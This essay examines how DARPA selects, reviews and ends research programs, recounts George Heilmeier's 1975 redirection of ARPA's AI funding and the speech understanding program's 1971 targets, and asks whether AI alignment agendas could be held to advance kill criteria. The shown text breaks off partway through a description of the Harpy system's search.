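# How DARPA judges and ends research programs, and whether alignment agendas could be held to kill criteria

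## How DARPA chooses, runs and ends a research program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War. President Eisenhower founded it in early 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Its mission has changed little since then. It aims to create technological surprises for other countries and prevent them for the United States. DARPA funding played a large part in developing the early internet, stealth aircraft and small GPS receivers. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

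DARPA does almost none of its research itself. Steve Welby, then deputy director of one of its technical offices, told a 2004 workshop that the agency had no laboratories, test facilities or production lines (National Research Council, *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development*, 2005). *DARPA S&T Program* (Urban, 2016) describes a small staff, with 98 program managers in one building in Arlington, Virginia, about 250 current programs, and some 2,000 contracts and other agreements. The budget was then about $3 billion a year, or roughly $12 million per program. DARPA uses "program" to mean a funded effort with one goal, a budget and an end date. Its performers are the companies, universities and laboratories that do the work. The program manager is the official who designs the program, picks the performers and recommends continuing or stopping.

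Governments have copied this arrangement for intelligence, energy and health research, and Britain has a similar agency that funds work on AI safety. Most of the interest has been in how DARPA finds ideas. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta note that writers on DARPA have also stressed its readiness to end projects that are not performing. That readiness is the part of the model most relevant to AI alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. A line of alignment work can go on for years without anyone having said what would end it.

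### From pitch to contract

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, was a program manager at DARPA from 2011 to 2014. The program she created, HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), ran for four and a half years and cost $80 million. Its subject was formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for writing software along with machine-checkable evidence that the software does what it should. Most experts at the time thought these techniques worked only on toy problems. *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) describes how such an idea becomes a program.

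A new manager's first job is to win approval for a program. The manager spends weeks or months talking to researchers and possible users and preparing answers to the Heilmeier Catechism, a standard set of eight questions. If the idea looks too doubtful for a full program, DARPA can first fund a "seedling", a small study meant to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". The manager then pitches to the Tech Council, which consists of the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leadership, for thirty minutes and takes questions for another thirty. Shortly afterwards, the manager hears whether to go ahead or rework the idea.

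A program formally needs approval from the manager's office director and then from the DARPA director, with no other layers of management between them. The extent to which ideas come from below has varied. Cheney and Van Atta studied the origins of nine programs and concluded that atypical programs are common. Anthony Tether, the director from 2001 to 2008, gave much more direction from above, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s Congress and the White House pushed the agency into programs meant to help American industry. Cheney and Van Atta also warn that they had easier access to programs DARPA likes to publicize. Fisher's account calls for the same caution, because she wrote it partly to encourage other academics to apply.

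After a program is approved, DARPA issues a public call for proposals, known as a Broad Agency Announcement. In the announcement, which Fisher calls a "meta-grant proposal," the program manager describes the goal and the pieces of work needed. Outside teams then propose to do them. A committee of government experts helps the manager judge the proposals against published criteria. Joshua Elliott, a program manager from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that he would tell his office's leadership which proposals he meant to fund, and they would sign off.

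The agency can also overrule its experts. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016) describes an engineer who claimed that a new armor would improve vehicles' survival of roadside bombs fivefold. The experts thought the limit was about twofold and advised rejection. DARPA funded the work anyway and reports a tenfold improvement. The agency chose this example itself, however, and gives no count alongside it of the times the experts were right.

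DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a current call for proposals, invites ideas outside any one named program. Teams must first send a short abstract, and only those the office invites may submit a full proposal. Reviewers first discard generic or boilerplate text, then rank what remains on scientific merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, plans for resilient software and realistic costs, in that order. A proposal must identify its major technical risks and explain how the team would reduce them, but the criteria don't cover when the team should give up.

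### The eight questions

George Heilmeier, who had helped lay the foundation for liquid crystal displays at the electronics company RCA, directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977 and spent part of that time in dispute with the AI researchers it funded. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives the current wording of his questions. HACMS illustrates what good answers look like, though the sample answers here are reconstructed from what its managers later published, not taken from Fisher's actual pitch.

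1. "What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon." A good answer describes a thing that an outsider would recognize if it existed, such as helicopter software that a skilled attacker cannot take over. "Advancing the state of the art in software verification" is a bad answer, because almost any work would satisfy it.

2. "How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice?" This calls for a baseline, with measurements where possible. A weak answer leaves out the strongest competing method or describes it as it stood a few years ago.

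3. "What is new in your approach", followed by "why do you think it will be successful?" The best answers point to something that has changed. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, name faster processors, more automation and the decision to write code and proof together instead of checking existing code afterwards. A bad answer offers the old method with more money.

4. "Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?" Here the manager should be able to name the people who would use the result and what they would do differently. It is no answer to say that cybersecurity is important.

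5. "What are the risks?" A useful answer lists the assumptions that could turn out false. For HACMS, one was that proofs could cover a program large enough to be of use. A useless one lists the hazards of every project, such as delays and staff turnover.

6. "How much will it cost?" A total of $80 million is only the start of a good answer. Without a breakdown by phase, nobody can work out what stopping halfway would save.

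7. "How long will it take?" A good answer gives dates for intermediate results as well as for the end. In a bad one the important result is due in the final month.

8. "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" The exam should be one that the work could fail, and preferably somebody other than the performers should set it. In 2017 a professional red team, hired to attack the system, got privileged access to one section of the mission computer on a Boeing helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard. The attackers knew the system well and still could not break out of that section to disrupt the flight. A demonstration under conditions of the performers' own choosing would have shown much less.

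Two of the questions could readily yield a kill criterion, meaning a result, stated in advance, that would end a line of research if it occurred or failed to occur by a set date. The question about risks supplies conditions for stopping, since each assumption on an honest list of risks can be restated as one. The question about exams supplies the test. A hypothetical criterion for HACMS might be that the program ends if no team has a small drone flying on verified control software by month 18.

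That sentence states what will happen if the result is bad, which the catechism doesn't require. The catechism's questions about exams and time supply only a result and a date, and the exams are described as checks for success. A manager could answer all eight questions very well, fail the mid-term exam and still argue that the program needs another year without contradicting the original pitch.

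The question "how is it done today" could be more useful than people usually recognize. Elliott spent perhaps $10 million to $12 million over four years on a program that used older language-processing methods to help analysts find causes and effects in large bodies of text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the custom system with a fine-tuned model, which did as well on the first pass and in some cases much better. He says that his premise was sound when he pitched it, but that he failed to foresee how fast the field would move. An exam written at the start might not have caught this, since the old system might have passed, but asking "how is it done today" again at every review would have.

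The list has changed over time. In 2004 Welby gave a version that DARPA had been using informally for some years. It had no question about risks, but it had one about the manager's strategy for transition, the handover of a result to a military service, another agency or industry. Two of its other questions were sharper than those on today's list: how much performance would improve, and which interim technical milestones were "required to prove the hypothesis". A manager who answers both has a number and an idea that the number is supposed to test, which is most of what a kill criterion needs.

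Other agencies have added to the list. ARPA-H, the American health research agency modeled on DARPA, uses ten questions, eight of them Heilmeier's, which the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* reproduces. One addition covers cost, accessibility and user experience, so that everyone can benefit from a result. The other covers how people might misperceive or misuse the program, and how to prevent that. Jason Matheny introduced the misuse question at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, according to The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* Both additions concern what happens if the research works. The misuse question could still supply a reason to end a program, though it would be unusual to end one because it was succeeding at something dangerous.

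The former managers whom The Learning Agency consulted mostly treat the catechism as an aid to thought. Steven Buchsbaum calls it a "useful conversation starter", and Bob Douglass calls it a first filter. Christian Macedonia would add a question about whether a program should be exempt from the framework altogether. Adam Russell is stricter. He thinks an agency may tailor the questions but should stick to them once it has settled on them. John Garofolo, a former IARPA manager who commented on the article, later added a question at another agency about the consequences of leaving an idea unpursued. That question is also useful at the end of a program, because answering it means considering what would be lost by stopping.

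### Milestones, reviews and the manager's discretion

Once the contracts are in place, the manager supervises the work. Elliott describes a kickoff meeting lasting several days, then gatherings every six months with as many as 200 people, working-group calls five times a week and day-long visits to individual performers. Fisher lists things to look out for on such visits, including teams that need more resources or help working together, and "approaches that despite initial promise are no longer worth pursuing".

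The formal side consists of milestones, which are results due by a stated date, often with a number attached. Managers set them at the outset, and according to the 2016 self-portrait, DARPA uses them to judge whether continued funding is justified. Welby told the 2004 workshop that the agency had no formal, agency-wide standard for identifying risks. Managers often worked out an approach with their contractors, and the resulting technical milestones then served as a kind of contract in which the manager owed the promised results to the DARPA director, who controlled the money.

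Many programs also run in phases. DARPA began the Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle program in the 1990s to develop pilotless strike aircraft. In the first phase, four companies competed for a year on paper designs, plans for managing risk and analysis of overall effectiveness. The second phase used prototypes to address particular risks, such as those of flying several aircraft together and giving them new orders in flight. A third phase, with a later model, was to address other risks, including what a formation does when it loses communication. Addressing a serious risk early makes it possible to stop a program before spending much on it.

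In a go/no-go review, DARPA decides at the end of a phase whether to fund the next one. The condition for continuing need not be technical. In 1975, when DARPA had to decide whether to build a stealth aircraft, Heilmeier refused to go forward unless the Air Force backed the program. The Air Force doubted that such a plane would be worth much. Malcolm Currie, a senior Pentagon official, won its support by promising that the money would not come out of existing Air Force programs, especially the F-16. The program, Have Blue, went ahead in 1976.

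A missed milestone provides information about a program, a go/no-go review is an occasion to act on that information, and a kill criterion settles in advance what the action will be. DARPA clearly has milestones and reviews, but its own description of how programs end leaves room for judgment, because it says a program stops if the results it could still produce do not justify further investment. A manager who has missed a target can argue, perhaps correctly, that the remaining results are worth the money.

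Elliott says managers have "broad latitude" once a program is approved. He generally briefed either his office's leadership or the director's level once a year on a program's status. He could replace a program's technical core on his own judgment, and did so when language models overtook it. Much of what would count as cancellation elsewhere therefore happens inside programs, where a manager drops one approach and moves the money to another without a public announcement.

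DARPA's culture is supposed to make bad news safe to report. The HTV-2, an experimental glider designed to fly at twenty times the speed of sound, failed about nine minutes into each of its two test flights, in 2010 and 2011. DARPA named the program's manager, Chris Schulz, program manager of the year for 2011. Rewarding ambitious failures gives managers less reason to hide them, but it may also give them less reason to stop early, if a failed flight brings more credit than a canceled one.

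### Four ways a program or a team's work can end

The commonest ending is expiry. A program reaches its planned date, usually after three to five years, and the money goes elsewhere. Welby said that DARPA might start another program in the same area, perhaps under the same manager, but that it treated each one as a fresh decision in which earlier spending carried no weight. Outsiders may see one continuous effort where DARPA sees several programs, each of which somebody had to justify from scratch. Expiry is no verdict on the research. HACMS finished with its helicopter test, and programs that missed their goals finish on schedule too. Elliott says that very few programs fail completely, since even those that miss their stated goals often advance a field in some other way. That may well be true, but it also means that a count of cancelled programs will understate the number that failed. (Figures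 on how often agencies of this kind stop projects early do exist, and they come from elsewhere.)

DARPA can also drop a team or an approach while keeping the program and its goal. Welby said bluntly, "Failing programs or contractors will be cut". A team that is dropped may still be capable, as Have Blue shows. DARPA began by funding small studies at three aircraft companies, and Lockheed, which it had not invited, asked to join without pay. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs, and Lockheed alone won the contract for the next phase. Northrop later built the B-2 stealth bomber.

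Early cancellation of a whole program is rarer and more informative. ALASA was a program to launch small satellites from a rocket carried under an aircraft. Tests showed that its new propellant was dangerously volatile, and DARPA ended development of the rocket at the end of 2015. Commercial companies were also making launches cheaper by other means, which contributed to the decision. Pamela Melroy, then deputy director of the Tactical Technology Office, explains in the 2016 self-portrait that the agency cancels a program by cutting the contract back to the work already performed plus a final report. She adds, "I’ve never seen a place as willing to stop funding." Melroy was a senior DARPA official speaking in a DARPA publication, so her remark is better evidence of what the agency values than of how often it stops funding.

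Finally, Congress can end a program by refusing to pay for it. In 2003, after an outcry over privacy, it cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA effort to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal data. Congress did this even though the program had not failed a technical test.

Of these endings, only dropping a performer and cancelling a program early show whether an agency acts on bad results. Programs expire regardless of their results, and Congress may act for unrelated reasons.

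A successful program also needs someone to take over its results. Have Blue's test aircraft flew in 1977, and the Pentagon moved the work straight into an Air Force program to build a real weapon. The Air Force received its first F-117A in 1981 and had deployed 59 by 1990. Most transitions are less direct. Elliott says getting a technology into use means "knocking on a thousand doors" in the bureaucracy, which takes different skills from inventing a program. HACMS has had a more diffuse influence. Formal methods are now DARPA's preferred way of producing resilient software, and reviewers under the 2026 call are to look for them where appropriate.

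### Why managers have to leave

Program managers serve for a limited time, and their badges show an expiration date. DARPA (2022) puts the usual stay at three to five years. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering* allows DARPA to fill at most 140 positions under a special hiring authority. It limits these appointments to four years, which the director may extend by up to two. Other program managers come on loan, as Fisher did from Tufts. She remained an employee of the university, which paid her and kept her tenured post open, and DARPA reimbursed it.

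The fixed term weakens several of the usual motives for keeping a failing program alive. A manager with a job to go back to does not need the program for a living, and, as Fisher puts it, nobody stays long enough to build an empire. A manager may still become attached to a program, but the 2016 self-portrait says that new managers arrive with no established loyalty to its ideas or performers and feel free to change or cut them. In many organizations the person who starts a project also decides whether to stop it, but DARPA's fixed terms tend to leave that decision to a successor.

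A DARPA program lasts three to five years and so does a manager's stay, but the manager first has to sell the program, issue the call for proposals and sign the contracts. The manager who sets a program's final tests will therefore often have left before they are run. Fisher, for example, ran HACMS for only the first half of its life. This turnover helps keep the grading honest, but it gives managers less reason to design the tests carefully. The limited term also tempts managers to take on too many programs. Elliott says that as soon as managers sell one program they are thinking about the next, and he counts spreading himself too thin among his mistakes. He describes things "falling through the cracks" when a manager has eight programs and fourteen transitions to look after.

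DARPA's *Our Research*, an archive page from 2016, warns that people who ran past programs may no longer be available to answer questions about them. The agency presents this loss of memory partly as an advantage, because veterans tend to cite an old failure as proof that something cannot be done. Its example is stealth, which earlier engineers could not achieve but new radar-absorbing materials and computer flight control had made possible. The argument has some merit, but it depends on someone preserving the reasons for the old failure. A newcomer who knows that a project stopped because its materials were inadequate can check whether they have improved, but without that knowledge may repeat the failure. A written kill criterion would help by leaving a record of which assumption failed.

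The other drawback is that a new manager who is free to cut a predecessor's bad projects can also cut the good ones. Welby told the workshop that new managers were often willing to redirect their predecessors' work. Transition suffers in particular, because it can take longer than the manager's remaining time at the agency. According to the 2016 self-portrait, a related weakness is that work an office would like to support does not happen if the office cannot find a capable manager who is fully committed to it.

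DARPA now appears to offer program managers shorter terms. Its *What is a Program Manager?*, as it stood in November 2026, offers a two-year appointment with a possible extension to four. Urban's figures from 2016 listed four-year terms, and Fisher wrote in 2021 of a six-year maximum. It is unclear whether this is a new policy or a new description of an old practice. If two years becomes the normal stay, hardly any manager will see a program through from proposal to final evaluation, and the decision to continue or stop it will nearly always fall to someone who inherited it. DARPA also got a new director, Stephen Winchell, in May 2025, and a year later it renamed two of its six technical offices, including the one where Fisher and Elliott had worked (DARPA, 2026).

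## Heilmeier's review of artificial intelligence research, 1975

When George Heilmeier became director of ARPA in January 1975, the agency was supporting a whole field of research as well as individual programs. It had been the main American funder of artificial intelligence for more than ten years. The agency became DARPA in 1972, but most people involved still called it ARPA. Its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) provided the money, most of which went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The work had no end date and, for most of that time, no agreed targets.

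*Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) quotes Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalling that in the 1960s his group told ARPA its plans only in general terms and then "did what we thought was right" with the money. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum describes his early proposals from Stanford as "little more than a handshake". He says nobody at ARPA objected if he decided halfway through a year that another problem was more interesting.

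This had begun to change before Heilmeier arrived. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a clear military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept the habits it had formed while complying. Around 1971 Stephen Lukasik, then ARPA's director, asked, "What has AI done for me lately?" The researchers answered with a long document. Feigenbaum thinks the most persuasive part was DENDRAL, a program of his that worked out the structure of organic molecules about as well as expert chemists did. At a conference soon afterwards, Lukasik drew the funding curve of a normal ARPA project, which fell to zero after five years. Then he drew a horizontal line and said it was AI, his long-term investment. The next director did not have to keep exempting AI from the usual ending.

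### Heilmeier's complaint

Heilmeier had worked since 1971 in the Pentagon office that oversees defense research, and he came to ARPA with doubts about AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces some of these doubts to a very skeptical survey of the field that the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote in 1973. The Pentagon responded to the survey by setting up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers. The panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill and reported before Heilmeier moved to ARPA.

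In an interview more than thirty years later, Heilmeier (2007) said that some of the AI research he found at ARPA was fine work and some was going to take a very long time. He objected that the research wasn't contributing to national security. The researchers told him that they did basic research and that his job was to get them money. He replied that they wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress, and that they expected to be paid without submitting proposals. In Roland's ruder version, Heilmeier says that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

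Some of Heilmeier's predecessors had stopped reading ARPA orders, the documents a director signs to release money, but he read and commented on every one. When researchers told him that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself. He admitted that he didn't understand some of the research and brought in other people to evaluate it. He cared about how ARPA could use AI "now, not 20 years from now".

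That is a reasonable thing for a defense agency to ask. Heilmeier had to justify the budget to a Congress that wanted to cut it, and he regularly told Congress what had gone badly as well as what had gone well. Basic research also had another federal sponsor, the National Science Foundation (NSF), and Heilmeier nicknamed the agency he had taken over "NSF West".

### The Easter Message

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, had been IPTO's first director in the early 1960s and started much of the research that Heilmeier was questioning. He returned to run the office in 1974. On Easter Sunday 1975 he began a long message to the heads of the laboratories he funded. He added to it after meeting Heilmeier on Monday and sent it on Wednesday, 2 April.

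Licklider (1975) warned that ARPA's leadership was devaluing basic research in favor of quick solutions to current military problems. But he conceded that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI and that it was natural for a new director to ask what the country's defense had gained. Most people in the Defense Department who heard that question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". He also admitted that IPTO had always been weak at connecting with the department.

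Licklider thought he and Heilmeier disagreed because they started from different axioms. Licklider assumed that computers able to understand speech and ordinary language would have profound consequences for the military, that AI would make it possible to interpret satellite photographs automatically, and that packet networks would change command and control. Heilmeier did not assume any of this. He wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed the work and would put some money into it now. More briefings could not easily settle the disagreement because the two men were asking different questions about the research.

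Licklider's practical goals were fairly close to military life, however. His list included a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through the repair of complex equipment, automatic interpretation of photographs, and a way to eliminate the excessive cost and delay of software. He and Heilmeier both wanted useful results but disagreed about how long to wait for them and whether research should begin from a particular military problem.

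Licklider's best argument was what AI research had already produced. He pointed to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and to pushdown lists, a way of storing data that programmers had come to use everywhere. He also cited the programming language LISP and programs with expert-level skill, such as DENDRAL, the medical program MYCIN and the algebra program MACSYMA. Much of this was a by-product of trying to make machines reason, so an exam on machine reasoning would not have measured most of its value.

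Of these examples, LISP supports Licklider best. AI researchers built list-processing languages because existing ones were too awkward for symbolic logic, and the National Research Council traces LISP's influence through automatic memory management to later languages such as Java, which nobody could have written into a milestone in 1960. Time-sharing is weaker evidence, because IPTO also paid for it for its own sake, and Roland treats its benefits as separate from AI's and quicker to arrive. DENDRAL arguably counts against Licklider. It began in 1965 and by about 1971 was good enough to win over a skeptical director, so at least one expert program could have passed a chemistry exam after five or six years.

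Another objection from the AI laboratories was that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". Les Earnest, who was at Stanford's AI laboratory and received the Easter Message, put it this way in a 1999 comment reported in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. He was referring to milestones in contracts for basic research, which Lukasik had been demanding before Heilmeier took over. The objection is hard to answer when a contract promises a particular discovery by a particular month, but it has less force against a limit on spending. A funder who can't predict when a discovery will come can still decide how long to pay for the search, and can ask at intervals whether the researchers have ruled anything out.

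By the end of his message, Licklider was proposing his own compromise, in which IPTO would keep its commitment to major scientific advances but devote much more of its effort to getting them into use, with companies and military laboratories joining the universities. He expected the budget to stay level or fall until the new arrangement had been shown to work. He saw his choice as "leave and fight or stay and join". He had already been planning to return to MIT in September, and he worried that Heilmeier would replace him with someone strongly focused on applications. Heilmeier eventually promoted Colonel David Russell, a physicist who had been Licklider's deputy.

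Licklider later blamed himself for part of the quarrel. Heilmeier had wanted to understand AI the way he understood liquid crystals, and Licklider wished he had been more patient and given Heilmeier "a physicist's presentation".

### Morse code, sonar and the compromise

According to the instructions Licklider passed on, ARPA would no longer fund AI in an "open-ended stream-of-research way". Most of the work would move to problems that would "test or measure the present capability of the field" to meet real military needs. ARPA would extend some contracts by perhaps six months while this happened. Licklider and Russell were to ask other agencies, such as the NSF, to take over the basic research or at least pay a fairer share of it.

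That last instruction was less practical than it sounds. Feigenbaum recalls that in this period an NSF grant for such work was typically $25,000 to $35,000 and at most about $75,000. ARPA had budgeted $1.25 million for one year of the main AI project at Stanford (1974), more than sixteen times the largest NSF grant. Theorists could perhaps have managed on the smaller sums, but for groups that built large experimental systems, a transfer to the NSF would have been close to a cancellation.

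Heilmeier listed six things IPTO could do for the department. He wanted computers to read Morse code through noise and other signals, and to pick out key words in a stream of speech. He would support speech understanding if the military had a clear use for it. IPTO was also to solve the department's software problem, contribute to command and control, and help another ARPA office with sonar. As Licklider reported them, none of the six included a number or a date. In 2007, Heilmeier remembered the Morse problem somewhat differently, as recognizing which operator was tapping the key. He said several university scientists worked on it and were "reasonably successful".

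The sonar work suited both sides better than anything else on the list. Finding Soviet submarines was one of Heilmeier's priorities, and underwater microphones produced long paper traces that experienced Navy analysts could read by eye. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had an AI approach to automating the analysts' work, called HASP, and in April 1975 IPTO was in the process of investing in it. Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, including some from the company Systems Control Technology, later published *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation*, a case study of the program, by then known as HASP/SIAP. A 1983 conference summary with the same title describes it as an expert system that interprets sonar data in context, with conventional signal processing as only one part of the task.

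HASP therefore continued after the review and gave AI researchers a new kind of problem to work on. Heilmeier called this group reasonably successful as well, but he had encouraged the project himself, and he did not give accuracy figures or say whether the Navy adopted it. The case is good evidence that a demand for applications can produce interesting research, but weaker evidence that Heilmeier's approach would have worked across the field, because Feigenbaum had already spent ten years building programs that captured the knowledge of experts.

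Heilmeier described the outcome as a bargain in which "I gave a little, they gave a little". The researchers would work on near-term problems that ARPA thought important, and ARPA would keep funding basic research. He could then tell Congress that the money was producing something useful.

### The review as Stanford saw it

Stanford's correspondence with IPTO casts doubt on Heilmeier's claim that AI researchers didn't write proposals. In February 1975, before the Easter Message, John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford AI Lab, answered a long set of comments from Licklider on a proposal that the laboratory was already revising (Stanford AI Lab, 1975). Heilmeier's complaint may have been fair about the 1960s, but by 1975 at least one major laboratory was writing proposals and revising them at IPTO's request.

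McCarthy promised an introduction that almost any non-scientist could follow, explaining what AI was, what problems it might solve and when. Technical material would move to appendices. He resisted leaving it out altogether because he could not defend his choice of approach, or his estimate of which smaller problems had to be solved first, in wholly non-technical terms. Researchers can usually state their aim without jargon, but a reviewer who sees only that statement can't tell whether the plan is good.

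Licklider had also asked McCarthy whether the laboratory could remove every mention of chess. McCarthy replied by quoting the Russian mathematician A. S. Kronrod, who had called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence. He added that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but you can't keep a thousand of them in a bottle while you study their genetics. He then admitted that most chess programs had been written for sport and had taught researchers little. He also addressed a proposed common approach to military software, arguing that the department should not impose a single method because any one method was too likely to be wrong.

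McCarthy was positive about the process. His group leaders now had a reasonably clear idea of what ARPA wanted, and one of them told him that the comments had "restored his faith in the government". McCarthy was writing to the man who controlled his funding, so some politeness is to be expected, but the changes he promised look like real improvements. Licklider reviewed the work as a sympathetic expert and seems to have been preparing the laboratory for less sympathetic readers.

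The tone had changed by 25 August, when IPTO told McCarthy that his latest proposal asked for considerably more than ARPA had budgeted and that one section was still not as definite as the office had requested. IPTO thought the new direction of the computer vision work looked very helpful. But headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, because work on understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". Two days later Russell (1975) wrote that the final decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director on 3 September. The exchange breaks off there, and it is unclear how much of the formal reasoning work ARPA went on to support.

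ARPA objected to the subject of the formal reasoning research and did not claim that the research was failing. The subject's later history makes that objection look worse than it probably did in 1975. McCarthy's laboratory was also working on program verification, a forerunner of the formal methods that HACMS used on a military helicopter some forty years later. A complete halt in 1975 could have been a false stop, ending work that would have succeeded. Yet Heilmeier had asked what the technology could do at the time, not in twenty years, and ARPA was right on that question. McCarthy had written in February that it was premature to reform the department's programming languages to suit verification, since nobody had yet shown that the technique worked on large programs.

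### How far the money fell

Accounts differ on whether Heilmeier cut or expanded AI research. Marvin Denicoff, who funded computer science at the Office of Naval Research, believed that Heilmeier had wanted to eliminate AI altogether. In Denicoff's account, quoted by Telepolis, Heilmeier asked the JASONs, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, to look into the field, and after a bitter fight settled for ending the speech understanding program. DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary magazine, however, lists AI among the efforts that Heilmeier "scaled up".

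Neither account fits the budget evidence well. In April 1975 Licklider reported that the overall AI budget would stay the same for the time being but would now have to cover applications too. According to Roland, IPTO's total budget stayed flat while Heilmeier was director, so high inflation gradually reduced what it could buy.

The larger change was in the kind of work IPTO funded. Roland puts the office's spending in the early 1970s at about 60 percent basic research and 40 percent applied. These proportions roughly reversed under Heilmeier, and in the 1980 budget they were 42 and 58 percent. If the total budget had stayed the same, this shift would have cut funding for basic research by 30 percent. That is only a rough guide to what happened to AI, because the figures cover everything IPTO funded, including computer networks, and 1980 is three years after Heilmeier left. Some of the shift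 may also have been in how the work was labeled. Feigenbaum recalls that after the Mansfield Amendment, ARPA's staff wrote their own military justifications and attached them to Stanford's proposals without the researchers ever seeing them.

The losses were uneven. Speech understanding researchers lost their program, and SRI, a California research institute that had committed heavily to robotics, suffered when ARPA moved money out of that area. Feigenbaum, who called Heilmeier "quite harsh on AI", remembered little or no cut to his own budget. His experience probably wasn't typical, because he was doing the sort of applied work that Heilmeier liked.

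Outside the favored laboratories, the field was growing quickly. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership in the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership is a poor measure of research funding, but this growth makes a general collapse unlikely. ARPA's spending on AI most likely held roughly level in cash and fell somewhat after inflation, while funding for basic research at a few leading laboratories was cut substantially.

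### A test, or a change of goal

ARPA's leadership described the redirection as a way to test what AI could do, and it was partly that, since a program for reading Morse code through noise either works or doesn't. But after meeting Heilmeier on 31 March, before anyone had results from the new problems, Licklider reported that "the transition will be made". No result in Morse code or sonar was going to bring back open-ended funding. Formal reasoning lost favor because of doubts about its relevance, and Licklider complained that the leadership was judging programs by asking military offices for their opinions.

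I would therefore call the episode mainly a change of goal, which a new director was entitled to make. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* similarly treats Heilmeier's term as the first prominent case of DARPA taking a narrower view of what it means to be useful to the armed services. A researcher in 1980 who learned that ARPA had turned against formal reasoning in 1975 could have inferred very little about the merits of formal reasoning, because the decision mostly reflected ARPA's priorities.

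The researchers were partly responsible for this, because they had accepted ten years of funding without saying what would count as failure. When a new director chose a standard for them, they had no agreed one to appeal to. DENDRAL had helped them with Lukasik because it was a definite achievement that an outsider could recognize. If they had committed early to a few more achievements of that kind, defined in the field's own terms, Heilmeier would have had something to judge besides military usefulness. He might still have ended the work, but he would have had to say that it was meeting its goals.

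## Two AI programs run against numerical targets: speech understanding and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

ARPA's speech understanding research already had a written standard to meet when Heilmeier began asking what AI research had achieved. In 1971, a group of scientists had specified how well a computer should understand spoken English by 1976, with limits on errors and computing time. Carnegie Mellon's system met the target, but DARPA still stopped large-scale funding of speech research for eight years. DARPA set dated targets again in the 1980s for a self-driving vehicle, which it cancelled even though the vehicle had passed a series of demonstrations.

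### The 1971 specification

Lawrence Roberts, then director of IPTO, wanted people to be able to talk to computers. Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) described the original request in a talk recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). ARPA asked a panel of experts whether they could build a system in three years that knew 10,000 words and understood any number of speakers in real time, even with background noise. After a couple of days they said no, but they thought a more modest system had a good chance in five years. According to the National Research Council, Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with a second five-year program.

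Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the panel's specification. By 1976 a system was to:

- accept connected speech, in which words run together without pauses
- work for many cooperative speakers with a General American accent
- work in a quiet room with a good microphone
- need only slight tuning for each speaker, who would have to adapt to it only in natural ways
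- know 1,000 words, which its designers could select to some extent
- handle a very restricted task with a highly artificial syntax
- interact gracefully with the user
- make semantic errors on fewer than 10 percent of sentences
- take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer running 100 million instructions per second

The panel gave all this a "moderate chance of success". In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon, puts the computing limit at about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

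A semantic error is a mistake about meaning. A sentence counted as correct if the system got a small word wrong but still sent the database the same query a perfect transcript would have produced.

The specification has firm numbers for vocabulary, errors and computing, but it doesn't define "many" speakers or explain how to judge graceful interaction. It also permits an artificial syntax without a measure of how artificial it could be, which turned out to be the most important gap.

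### How Harpy found a sentence

One system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, met the target. It handled spoken requests about a collection of documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Before Harpy processed any speech, its designers defined every permitted request in a grammar, and a compiler turned that grammar into a network of words. Each route through the network from start to finish spelled out a permitted sentence. Erman and colleagues illustrate the method with a seven-word toy grammar that allows six sentences: "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then by "everything" or "something".

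The compiler then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how neighboring words change each other's sounds. Harpy's full vocabulary of 1,011 words produced a network of 15,000 nodes, each standing for a short piece of sound. Compiling it took 13 hours of computer time.

When someone spoke, the system divided the sound into segments and went through them from left to right. It did three things at each segment:

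1. It moved from every node still in contention to all the nodes that could come next.
2. It scored how well each new node matched the segment, and added the score of the best route leading to that node.
3. It found the highest total and discarded every node whose total fell short of it by more than a set margin.

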